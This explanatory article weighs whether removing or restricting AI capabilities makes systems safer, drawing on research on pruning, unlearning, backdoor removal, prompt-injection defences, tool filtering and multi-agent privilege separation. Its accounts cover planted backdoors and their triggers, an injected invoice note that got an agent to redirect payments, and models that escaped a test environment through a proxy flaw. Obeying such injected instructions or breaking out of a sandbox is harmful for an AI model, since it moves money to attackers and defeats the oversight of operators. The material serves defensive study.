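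How much a poor answer matters depends on what the attacker could have got elsewhere. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that is partly based on how much the output adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools. Output that is often wrong scores lower if an expert has to pick out the parts that work. In the draft's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4j flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that let a model find it today would score zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. Anthropic judged the Amazon bypass to be minor partly because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion because its products had been suspended, although it did name the models it had tested.

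The quality of the answer also affects what "possible" should mean in the argument. A language model gives every string of text some probability, so even a model trained only on recipes has a minute chance of producing a working exploit. An attacker can't make use of that chance, because a prompt can shift probability only towards something the model already contains. If no part of the model encodes how to write malware, the attacker will get a model that complies but writes malware that doesn't work. So unless the prompt supplies the missing knowledge, the developer only needs to remove the competence, even though the probability of a working exploit never reaches zero.

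The argument gives developers a reason to remove a behaviour but doesn't explain how. Many unlearning methods have turned out only to reduce the starting weight further, which means an attacker needs a slightly longer prompt. Arora and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed their small models' knowledge more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it also damaged their knowledge of the source it was supposed to favour. Wolf and colleagues recommend controlling a model's internal workings while it runs. Developers would have to find the ill-behaved source before they could delete it, and Wolf and colleagues had to build a substitute because they could not isolate it in a real model.

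## Why a capability has no fixed place in the weights

The fax functions in the hypothetical image converter had names and line numbers, so the owner only had to decide whether anyone needed them. But a language model's ability to write malware is spread over many weights, and most of those weights seem to contribute to other abilities too.

### How neurons share their work

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Many neurons also replace a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU, which leaves the neuron inactive on that input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers that represents what the network is processing at that moment.

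Deleting a capability would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons do, such as those in image-recognition networks that respond only to curves. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. Geoffrey Hinton and others described this arrangement, known as distributed representation, in 1986.

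One explanation for this sharing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activations across a layer. A layer of 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, each active feature makes others look faintly active too. This interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom appear together.

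Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to encode five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Suppose the shop's assistant had only two neurons and three features: malware, the returns policy and courtesy. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart. The next layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers that give the feature's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If only the returns policy is active, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which becomes zero. The network therefore reads any single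 active feature without error. The table gives each feature's reading when it appears alone, before and after two attempts to delete malware.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Original reading | Neuron 1 deleted | Malware direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Returns policy | −0.97 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Courtesy | 0.26 | −0.97 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

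Deleting a neuron removes most of the returns policy but only half of the malware. Deleting the malware direction, by subtracting the part of the activations that points along it, removes malware completely but also weakens each of the other features by a quarter. The damage is worse when the assistant needs policy and courtesy at once, because their directions add up to the exact reverse of the malware direction and the deletion erases the whole signal. Both readings fall from 0.5 to zero, and the assistant can no longer explain the returns policy politely.

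Directions are extremely crowded in a layer with only two neurons. In a layer with thousands, they overlap far less, and subtracting one would do little harm to the others. But someone has to find the right direction first, and writing malware depends on many features, including some that any programming assistant needs.

Networks can also compute with features that share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, which would take two neurons per input without sharing. Each neuron served a single input when all the inputs were present, but many inputs when each was present only once in a thousand times. At frequencies in between, the most important inputs tended to have their own neurons while less important ones shared. Some neurons mainly cancelled interference from another neuron, so deleting one of them would harm a computation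 it seems to have no part in. If large models behave the same way, specialised hazardous knowledge is likely to share neurons with other features, because it is rare in the training text.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks. Researchers have extracted millions of features from such models, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons, but the same extraction methods can produce interpretable features even without superposition. Neurons can also become polysemantic, each responding to several features, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Researchers have repeatedly observed this sharing, and it matters more than its cause to someone who wants to delete a capability.

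Elhage and colleagues argue that a complete list of a model's features would be a big step towards showing that the model will never behave in a certain way. The mail administrator had such a list. In a network without superposition, one could make the list by going through the neurons one at a time. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising activations during training, but this made the networks perform worse, and the researchers expected a large model to lose a lot of performance.

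### No unreachable code

Static reachability analysis works on ordinary programs because most functions cannot call most others, so some, like the converter's `self_test`, can never run.

In a typical network, each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Tracing back from a reply about the returns policy leads to nearly every neuron in the model, and so does tracing back from a piece of malware. The analysis would keep everything. (Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each piece of text, are a partial exception.)

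In *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted program slicing, a technique for finding the statements in a program that can affect a chosen result. They noted that almost every neuron affects every output, so a useful slice has to depend on how much each neuron contributes. Their tool first records each neuron's average activation over all the training data. It then runs the inputs of interest and measures how far each neuron departs from its average. It works backwards from the output, at each step keeping the neurons that contributed most, with a user-set threshold determining how many to keep.

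Zhang and colleagues used the method to cut image-recognition networks down to a subset of their categories, and the smaller networks could stay above 80% accuracy without retraining. But finding that a neuron contributes little is weaker than finding that code cannot be reached. A neuron below the threshold still has some effect on the inputs tested, and it may have a large effect on others. Debloating tools that record sample runs carry a similar risk, but for programs, at least, static analysis is a cautious alternative.

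### Pruning a network down to one task

Pruning means deleting neurons or other parts of a trained network. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether pruning could remove one skill and keep another. They began with an artificial task in which they knew exactly what the skills were.

The task is to say whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input has 18 task bits and six control bits, and each control bit has three task bits of its own. If one control bit is on, the network has to classify its three task bits, so 1, 0, 1 is even. If three are on, it has to classify all nine of their task bits together. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of subtasks, one using the first three control bits and the other the last three. The families shared no task bits, so a programmer could have written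 them as two separate functions.

The researchers then tried to keep the nine-bit subtask from the first family and remove the one from the second. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the error on the wanted subtask, then deleted neurons starting with the lowest scores. Performance fell quickly, so after pruning they trained for another 1,000 steps, too few to learn a nine-bit subtask from scratch. If a pruned network regained the skill in that time, some of the machinery for it must have survived.

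Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the wanted subtask to 98% accuracy. Even then, they could often recover some performance on the unwanted subtask, so in those cases pruning had suppressed the skill without removing it. Nothing in the training had favored keeping the two skills separate, and the outcome depended heavily on the random numbers with which training began. In some networks pruning robustly removed the unwanted subtask, while in others with the same design and training data the two remained entangled, and certain neurons scored highly for both families.

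Michaud and colleagues then added such a reward. Before pruning, they trained the networks further on the wanted subtask alone, with a penalty called the group lasso:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

Here θ stands for the weights, and each group g contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron, along with its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its sum). Training minimises the error on the wanted subtask plus λR, where λ, here 0.001, sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to R, and one with weights 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. The penalty pushes a weak neuron towards zero as strongly as it pushes a strong one, so a neuron that does little for the wanted subtask goes all the way to zero. The training includes no examples of the unwanted subtask, so nothing counteracts the penalty on weights that serve only that subtask.

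After 10,000 steps of this, the researchers could prune the networks much further without losing the wanted subtask, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. The unwanted subtask therefore appears to have been removed, at least as judged by a short attempt at retraining. The networks became sparser and lost the skill together, which suggests that entanglement comes partly from how people train networks and is not a fixed property of them.

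Michaud and colleagues then pruned a real language model, the small Llama-3.2-1B, aiming to keep its ability to predict the next token in Python code. They removed neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Testing each part separately would have taken too long, so they estimated its importance from the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a tiny change in each weight. Pruning the least important parts quickly made the model worse at Python, but a modest amount of further training on Python repaired the damage. The group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance, and pruning directly and then retraining was more efficient overall.

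Michaud and colleagues found that deleting a model's least relevant parts worked better at first than deleting parts at random, but the gap closed during retraining. In one comparison, they deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the carefully pruned model was back to the original's error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. They concluded that the model did not seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their method could identify.

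The method may partly explain this result. For neurons, estimated importance correlated fairly well with the true effect of deletion (0.80 on a logarithmic scale). For residual dimensions the correlation was 0.05, so choosing the "relevant" ones was close to choosing at random. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better. Thousands of steps of retraining can also hide a bad choice, because the model has time to relearn what it lost.

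Pruning was still a good way to make a small Python model. For a given model size and amount of training data, it did much better than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. On the simpler problem of recognising handwritten even digits, pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons than the alternatives.

However, Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models and digit networks only on the narrow task. A Llama model that had lost half its neurons and trained only on Python may have lost its knowledge of recipes and French, or may have kept it in a form that a little training would restore. The only evidence that the group lasso can remove a skill comes from the parity networks, whose skills were designed to have nothing in common, whereas writing Python and writing malware in Python share a great deal.

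### Pruning away a planted behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and can later activate with a trigger. It is the closest thing a network has to an unused feature, because the owner never needs it. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to remove backdoors by deleting neurons that stayed inactive on inputs without the trigger, much as some debloating tools delete functions that never ran.

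Liu and colleagues reproduced three backdoor attacks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person, a speech network misclassified spoken digits when the recording contained a certain noise, and a traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a sticky note on them. They ran clean inputs through each network, ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activation, and deleted them from the least active upwards until accuracy had fallen by about four percentage points. The attacks' success rates dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. These drops required deleting 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, which shows that the networks had a lot of spare capacity.

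Liu and colleagues then found that an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the neurons that the legitimate task uses. In the speech network, bringing the attack's success rate back down to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points. In the face network, accuracy on ordinary faces was below 23% by the time the backdoor's success rate fell. The first attacks had been easy to prune only because nobody had tried to hide them. No programmer can merge a fax function into a PNG function so completely, though some code comes close.

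They responded with fine-pruning, which deletes idle neurons and then trains the network a little more on clean data. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which each attack succeeded.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Further training only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | original | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | adapted to pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | original | 77 | 43.5 | 2 |
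| Speech | adapted to pruning | 78 | 52 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | original | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | adapted to pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning, which prunes a network and then trains it further on clean data, reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Each step counters backdoors that the other misses. Training on clean data hardly changes the neurons that clean data never activates, so a backdoor there survives training, but pruning deletes those neurons. Pruning misses a backdoor that shares neurons with the legitimate task, but the extra training changes the weights it depends on, so entanglement helps the defender in this case. Liu and colleagues pointed out that ordinary software had no counterpart to this second step, because at the time nobody could automatically rewrite a program's functions to remove whatever else was hidden in them.

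A backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses is much smaller than the ability to write malware, and it has no legitimate use that the clean data might reinforce. The attacker in these tests also could not retrain the network after the defender had finished. Liu and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem even for backdoors, and an attacker might still find starting weights from which further training would not remove one.

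### Cutting what a model inherits

Developers often download a public model and fine-tune it for a specific task. An attacker can download the same parent model, work out which inputs fool it and try them on the fine-tuned child. *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this works. Depending on the type of flaw, between 53% and 98% of the malicious inputs prepared using the parent also fooled the child. Some set off backdoors, and others were adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with small changes chosen to cause a mistake.

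Zhang and colleagues blame weights that the child's task does not need, which they say enlarge the attack surface. Their tool, ReMoS, runs the child's training data through the parent and counts how often each neuron is active. A weight scores highly if it connects two neurons that are often active. ReMoS ranks the weights by this score, subtracts each weight's rank by size, and resets the weights with the lowest results to zero before fine-tuning. The subtraction is meant to remove more of the large weights, which hold more of the parent's knowledge, including whatever makes it easy to fool.

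On image networks, ReMoS cut inherited flaws by 63% to 86% and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. On BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, it cut inherited adversarial weaknesses by 40% and backdoors by 50% to 61%. Results varied widely around these averages. For example, one backdoor in a RoBERTa model that classified film reviews still worked 86% of the time, down from 97%. Pruning the smallest weights, a common way to compress models, had almost no effect on the language models' backdoors.

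In *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) doubted that a neuron's activity is a good guide to its relevance. Their tool, SeaM, searches directly for a set of weights that can perform the target task. It gives every weight an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise the error on the task plus the share of weights left on. When they used it to cut image classifiers down to some of their categories, it removed about 90% of the weights and raised average accuracy on those categories by almost six points.

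For the tests of inherited flaws, SeaM removed about half the weights, while ReMoS removed 10% from one network and 3% from the other. Malicious inputs fooled the networks 73% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 29% with ReMoS and 16% with SeaM. SeaM's accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of that from ordinary fine-tuning. This looks like good evidence that deleting more of a network makes it safer.

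These numbers, though, measure only how often attacks built on the parent also work on the child. In both sets of experiments the attacker could study the parent but not the child, so an attack failed whenever the child had become sufficiently different. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest inheritance in image networks trained from scratch, which shared no weights with the parent and were much less accurate. Qi and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut inheritance after ordinary fine-tuning from 79% to 44% in one network, even though it deletes nothing from the finished model. Debloating gave programs a similar, temporary protection when it moved code-reuse gadgets to new addresses. An attacker who can probe the child directly has less need to study the parent.

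Neither group tested how much training would bring back a category or skill that the tool had cut. Qi and colleagues also worked only with image classifiers, which have a fixed list of possible answers, so a developer can state exactly which ones to keep. A language model has no such list, and the shop cannot specify in advance every sentence its assistant will need. Later work, including *NeMo* (2025), trains networks so that their functions are separable from the start.

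## Whether narrow models are harder to exploit

A shop that can't cleanly remove malware capabilities from a general model could instead use a model that does only the shop's work. Security engineers have long preferred this approach. Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s, a program should have only the authority its job needs.

Stephen Casper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023) extended the idea from what a program may do to what a model knows, arguing that an advanced model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its application requires. The main attraction is protection against failures that nobody has foreseen, which uninstalling Sieve also provides. A developer who trains refusals has to anticipate the bad requests, but a model with no abilities outside its job also lacks the dangerous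 ones that nobody thought to test.

Casper distinguishes passive scoping, which leaves a model able to do only the wanted task, from active scoping, which removes specific unwanted abilities. A narrow model is an attempt at passive scoping. Casper does not want every model to be very narrow, since many applications need broad abilities. Casper also warns that ordinary fine-tuning will not produce a properly scoped model, because it rewards outward behaviour, and the studies Casper cites suggest that it changes little of what the model learned in pretraining.

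Ignorance may also make a model easier to exploit. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that a model should still understand dishonesty and manipulation, so that it can notice when someone attempts them. An AI shop assistant that doesn't know about refund fraud might be an easy target for it.

People call a model narrow for different reasons. Its developer may have trained it on only one job, it may be a general model that has learned to refuse requests outside its job, or it may be a general model with few tools (functions it can call to act on the world, such as sending an email or issuing a refund). An attacker faces a different obstacle in each case, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

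### Training on one task from the start

A model trained on only one task should have no other capabilities to exploit. But Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any field are currently general, and that most specialised models are general models with some extra training. They ran an experiment to see why training a narrow model from scratch might be hard.

The researchers used another version of the odd-or-even parity task from their pruning experiments, with four simple subtasks that each had their own four bits and a composite subtask that covered all 16. They trained 40 networks on all five subtasks together, and 27 learned the composite subtask within two billion training examples. They then trained 40 networks on the composite subtask alone, and none learned it.

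The composite subtask is hard to learn directly because a partial solution helps almost not at all. A network that uses only 15 of the 16 bits does no better than guessing, since the last bit can reverse the answer. The simple subtasks, with four bits each, are much easier, and a network that has learned them can combine their results. Suppose the four groups are 1011, 0110, 1000 and 1111. The first and third contain an odd number of ones, so the network can write the groups as 1, 0, 1, 0. That list has two ones, so the whole set is even. Michaud and colleagues suggest that their networks did something like this, working out the groups in one layer and combining them in the next. Consistent with this, networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite subtask more slowly and less often (19 of 40).

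If real skills build on one another in this way, a developer who wants a model to do one thing may have to teach it many others it will never need. Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is fairly contrived and that nobody knows how strong the effect is elsewhere. They note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text.

The shop's assistant probably needs broad training, because customers complain in many styles and about many subjects, and a model trained only on returns policies would not understand most of their complaints. For work that involves open-ended language, developers therefore start with a broadly pretrained model and look for something else to leave out.

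### Leaving out obedience

*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that has not been trained to follow instructions. A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, only continues text. Developers then usually teach it to follow instructions by training it on examples of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model may also follow instructions that a stranger has written in a product review. Piet and colleagues reasoned that a model without this training would have no particular tendency to do so.

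Many applications send a model the same instruction, P, again and again, each time with different data, D. P might be "summarise these reviews", and D the reviews themselves. An ordinary application joins the two and sends P + D to a general model M, which has no reliable way to tell the developer's instruction from one that an attacker has hidden in the data. Jatmo replaces M with a model F that receives only the data. The developer builds F in three steps:

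1. Collect harmless sample inputs D₁, D₂ and so on.
2. Have a general model produce the right output for each, Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ).
3. Fine-tune a base model on the pairs until F(Dᵢ) closely matches Rᵢ.

F learns to summarise reviews without being given an instruction to do so. Piet and colleagues took the idea from databases, where programmers send commands separately from user data to stop attackers from inserting their own commands through a form.

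"Jatmo: Prompt Injection Defense by Task-Specific Finetuning" describes models built for seven tasks, including summarising reviews, translating into French and detecting toxic comments, with 400 or fewer training examples for each. Their output quality stayed within 2% of that of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the general model used as their teacher. The attacks were instructions, planted in the inputs, to print only the word "HACKED". The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models, where only two of 23,400 attempts worked.

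The test was somewhat generous to Jatmo. Piet and colleagues had picked ten of their 13 attacks on each task from a public collection by how well they worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model without the defence. An output also counted as a success only if it contained nothing but the target word. (The researchers read the outputs for one task by hand and found four partial successes in 3,900 attempts, so this second choice made little difference.)

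Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried a stronger attack, which combines and varies injected instructions to find versions that work. They trained three base models to summarise reviews of beauty products and gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same training for comparison. The attacks tried to make each model add a particular word to its summary or state the current date. The last column of the table shows how closely the models' summaries matched the reference summaries, where 1 is a perfect match.

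| Model | Instruction-tuned beforehand | Successful attacks | Match with reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | no | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | no | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | no | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | yes | 100% | 0.88 |

So the protection is real but much weaker than the original figures suggested. The last row is the most informative about narrowness, because GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same training on the same single task as the other models and still obeyed every injected instruction. Piet and colleagues had expected this, writing that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model would probably not work because it can already interpret many tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo also differs from the other models in size and many other ways, which could explain some of the result. But the result suggests that Jatmo works because its models lack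 instruction tuning, and that training on a single task adds little protection by itself.

The successful attacks show how much a base model has already learned. Suri and McCrae found that their models sometimes obeyed words such as "append" or "ignore", which they attribute to the tutorials and programming forums in the pretraining text. Words associated with programming could make a model abandon the reviews and start writing code, so its single task had evidently not replaced its other abilities.

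Suri and McCrae also conclude that better summarisers are easier to hijack. Their table fits this, but it has only four rows. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, which inflates its score in the last column.

Jatmo suits summarising a shop's reviews but not running the shop's chat assistant, because it needs a separate model for each fixed instruction. Piet and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for interactive chat, where each request is different. They also did not design it to stop jailbreaks or adversarial examples. A dishonest competitor can still post a false review, which the model will summarise.

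### Teaching a general model to decline other work

A conversational assistant has to follow instructions, so the shop's remaining option for changing the model itself is to make it follow only relevant ones. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared ways of doing this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They took general models with one to eight billion parameters, allowed a few kinds of task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and tried to make the models refuse everything else.

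The simplest method is a system prompt, an instruction placed before each request, telling the model to answer only questions about sentiment. Every other method kept this prompt and added to it. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct answers to allowed requests and on a fixed refusal for other requests. Direct preference optimisation used the same material, arranged as preferred and rejected replies. A probe is a small separate network that uses the model's activations to determine whether the request goes through.

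Circuit breakers, which other researchers had invented to block dangerous requests, act on the activations directly. Let r(x) be the model's activations on request x before this training, and r′(x) its activations afterwards. Training reduces a weighted sum of two quantities, one for allowed requests, x₁, and one for unwanted requests, x₂:

‖r(x₁) − r′(x₁)‖² and max(0, cos(r(x₂), r′(x₂)))

The left-hand quantity is the squared distance between the old and new activations, so reducing it preserves how the model processes allowed requests. The right-hand quantity is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Reducing it turns the activations on unwanted requests away from their original direction, so the model can no longer process those requests coherently. When Yunis and colleagues asked such a model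 for a letter to its younger self, it repeated "TV" over and over.

The table gives average results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, when six kinds of language task were allowed. The unwanted requests used in training came from mathematics and program execution. The new kinds, which appeared only in the test, included general requests, such as those for recipes.

| Method | Allowed requests refused | Unwanted requests of familiar kinds refused | Unwanted requests of new kinds refused |
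|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The results varied a lot between tasks, but the last column matters most for least privilege, because a narrow model is meant to refuse even the kinds of request nobody listed. Nearly every method could train a model to refuse the kinds of request in its training examples. On new kinds, the fine-tuned model refused even less often than the model with only a system prompt. It had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its job. Fine-tuning did much better in other experiments with more varied examples of unwanted requests. Circuit breakers needed less variety, but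 Yunis and colleagues found them hard to tune, because small changes in training length changed the results a lot.

Yunis and colleagues then attacked the restricted models with adversarial prompts. The attacker could write anything in the request but not change the system prompt. Some attacks imitated a new system prompt, some put an allowed request before the unwanted one, and one used a second language model to keep rewriting the request. The models with only a system prompt or fine-tuning did poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe generally held up better, though the probe also rejected many legitimate requests. Yunis and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was close to perfect.

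They offer a possible reason for the difference. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's activations mainly on the last few words of a request, while circuit breakers changed them throughout the request. An attacker therefore has more unchanged processing to work with in a fine-tuned model.

All the methods leave the general model in place. The probe is a separate network, and the methods that retrained the model added a small set of new weights and kept the original ones frozen. The restricted model still has its other abilities, much as Chipotle's ordering bot could still write Python after the company changed the interface. Yunis and colleagues therefore suppressed the unwanted capabilities rather than removing them. That may be enough to stop people from using a shopping bot as a free programming assistant, since they can easily find another one, but it gives little protection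 against someone who has the weights.

### Taking tools away

Tools are ordinary software outside the model, so withholding a tool counts as deletion, just as uninstalling Sieve or removing a customer-service bot's transcript feature does.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools in several steps, works in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace. It might have to pay a bill while one of the documents it reads contains a hidden instruction to send money to the attacker. The test combines 97 tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases.

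One of the defences they tried was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools it will need for the task, and the rest become unavailable. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, can be left able to read email but not send it. With the filter, attacks on an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a similar attack on the same model in a separate experiment without the filter. The filter works well because many of the tasks only require reading something, while the attacker usually needs to change or send something.

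Debenedetti and colleagues also describe where the filter fails. Sometimes the agent can't choose its tools in advance because its next step depends on what it finds. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. If an agent handles a series of tasks, an attacker's instruction could tell it to wait until it has the right tool. Some attacks need no tool at all. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, a hotel can hide an instruction in its listing telling the agent to recommend that hotel.

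More recent tests give similar results. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, ran AgentDojo's banking and Slack cases with the agent in an isolated compartment on seL4, a very small operating-system core. The core refuses any call to a function that the compartment has not been granted. Alhindi wanted the limits enforced by something small enough to verify, because an agent's limits are only as good as the software that imposes them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the one proxy that connected them to the outside. (Log4j's administrators had learned something similar about settings.)

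When the agent could use every function, attacks succeeded in 358 of 747 runs, or 48%. When it had only the functions its task needed, they succeeded in 52, or 7%. The model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, was still shown the full list of functions, and the attacks still led it to attempt 2,095 forbidden calls, all of which failed. The agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks under these limits and 68% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

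Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required, to represent an attacker in full control of the agent. The attack succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all the functions and in 67 with the limited set, so the protection from limiting functions doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Every attack that got through, with the script or with the model, used only functions that the user's own task needed. About half of the successful attacks on the model used the function for sending money. The agent had that function in order to pay a bill, but permission to call it doesn't limit who receives the money.

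These figures are a best case for least privilege, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's model solution. A developer who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would grant more, and more attacks would succeed. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer (2026) tries to limit these extra permissions with a method that chooses which tools the agent can see at each step of a task. Iyer argues that an unnecessary high-risk tool enlarges the attack surface simply by being available. On a controlled benchmark, the method eliminated the high-risk calls that injected instructions were meant to cause.

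Relying on the model to leave unnecessary tools alone works badly. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 500 attacks per model in each of two agent designs. On average, carefully crafted attacks succeeded 91% of the time when the agent chose its actions step by step and 79% when it wrote a plan first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2024. If it continues, withholding tools will become more important as models improve.

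### Narrow agents in a team

A job that needs many tools can be split among several agents, each with only a few. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test of this with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. When the tools were divided between separate agents, only two attacks (0.31%) succeeded. When the agents also had to pass information in a fixed format, none did. The attacks had been selected because they beat the single agent, so these results may not apply to an attacker who knows about the split and plans for it.

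Alhindi's experiments show how such an attacker might work. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One agent could only read email, one checked invoices, one approved payments, one made them, and a coordinator managed the work and the list of payees. Under a rule of thumb from Meta, an agent should have at most two of three properties: reading untrusted text, having access to private data, and being able to change or send something. Each agent followed the rule, but the team as a whole broke it because the agents passed text to one another.

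Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note passed through the email agent and the invoice agent to the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. No agent exceeded its permissions. Code-reuse attacks on ordinary programs work similarly.

Alhindi's solution was to replace the email agent with a simple program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards the rest. In 40 further runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The program is safer than any narrow model in the experiment because it contains no language model for an email to manipulate. This solution was possible only because the team needed just a few fixed details from each email. It wouldn't work for a shop assistant that has to understand customers' complaints,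 because the assistant needs to read the customers' own words.

### Models with nothing left to remove

Some neural networks are already so narrow that they have no spare capabilities to remove. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a label. It doesn't follow instructions or call tools, and it contains no information about malware. Adversarial examples still cause the best classifiers to mislabel images, including classifiers that match or exceed human performance in some settings. Training on such examples helps somewhat but takes a lot of computation.

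Programs that play the board game Go are an even better test, because they are extremely narrow and extremely good at their task. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. An opponent can only place stones or pass, so KataGo has about as few entry points as a useful system can have. It also trains by playing against itself, which might be expected to expose its weaknesses.

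Wang and colleagues trained programs to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run the copy on any position but could not see its weights. Their first successful program tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack. The new adversary learned to trick KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The adversary was weak at Go in general and lost to human amateurs. Strong human players could learn its strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

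The weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including repeated rounds of training against new adversaries and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

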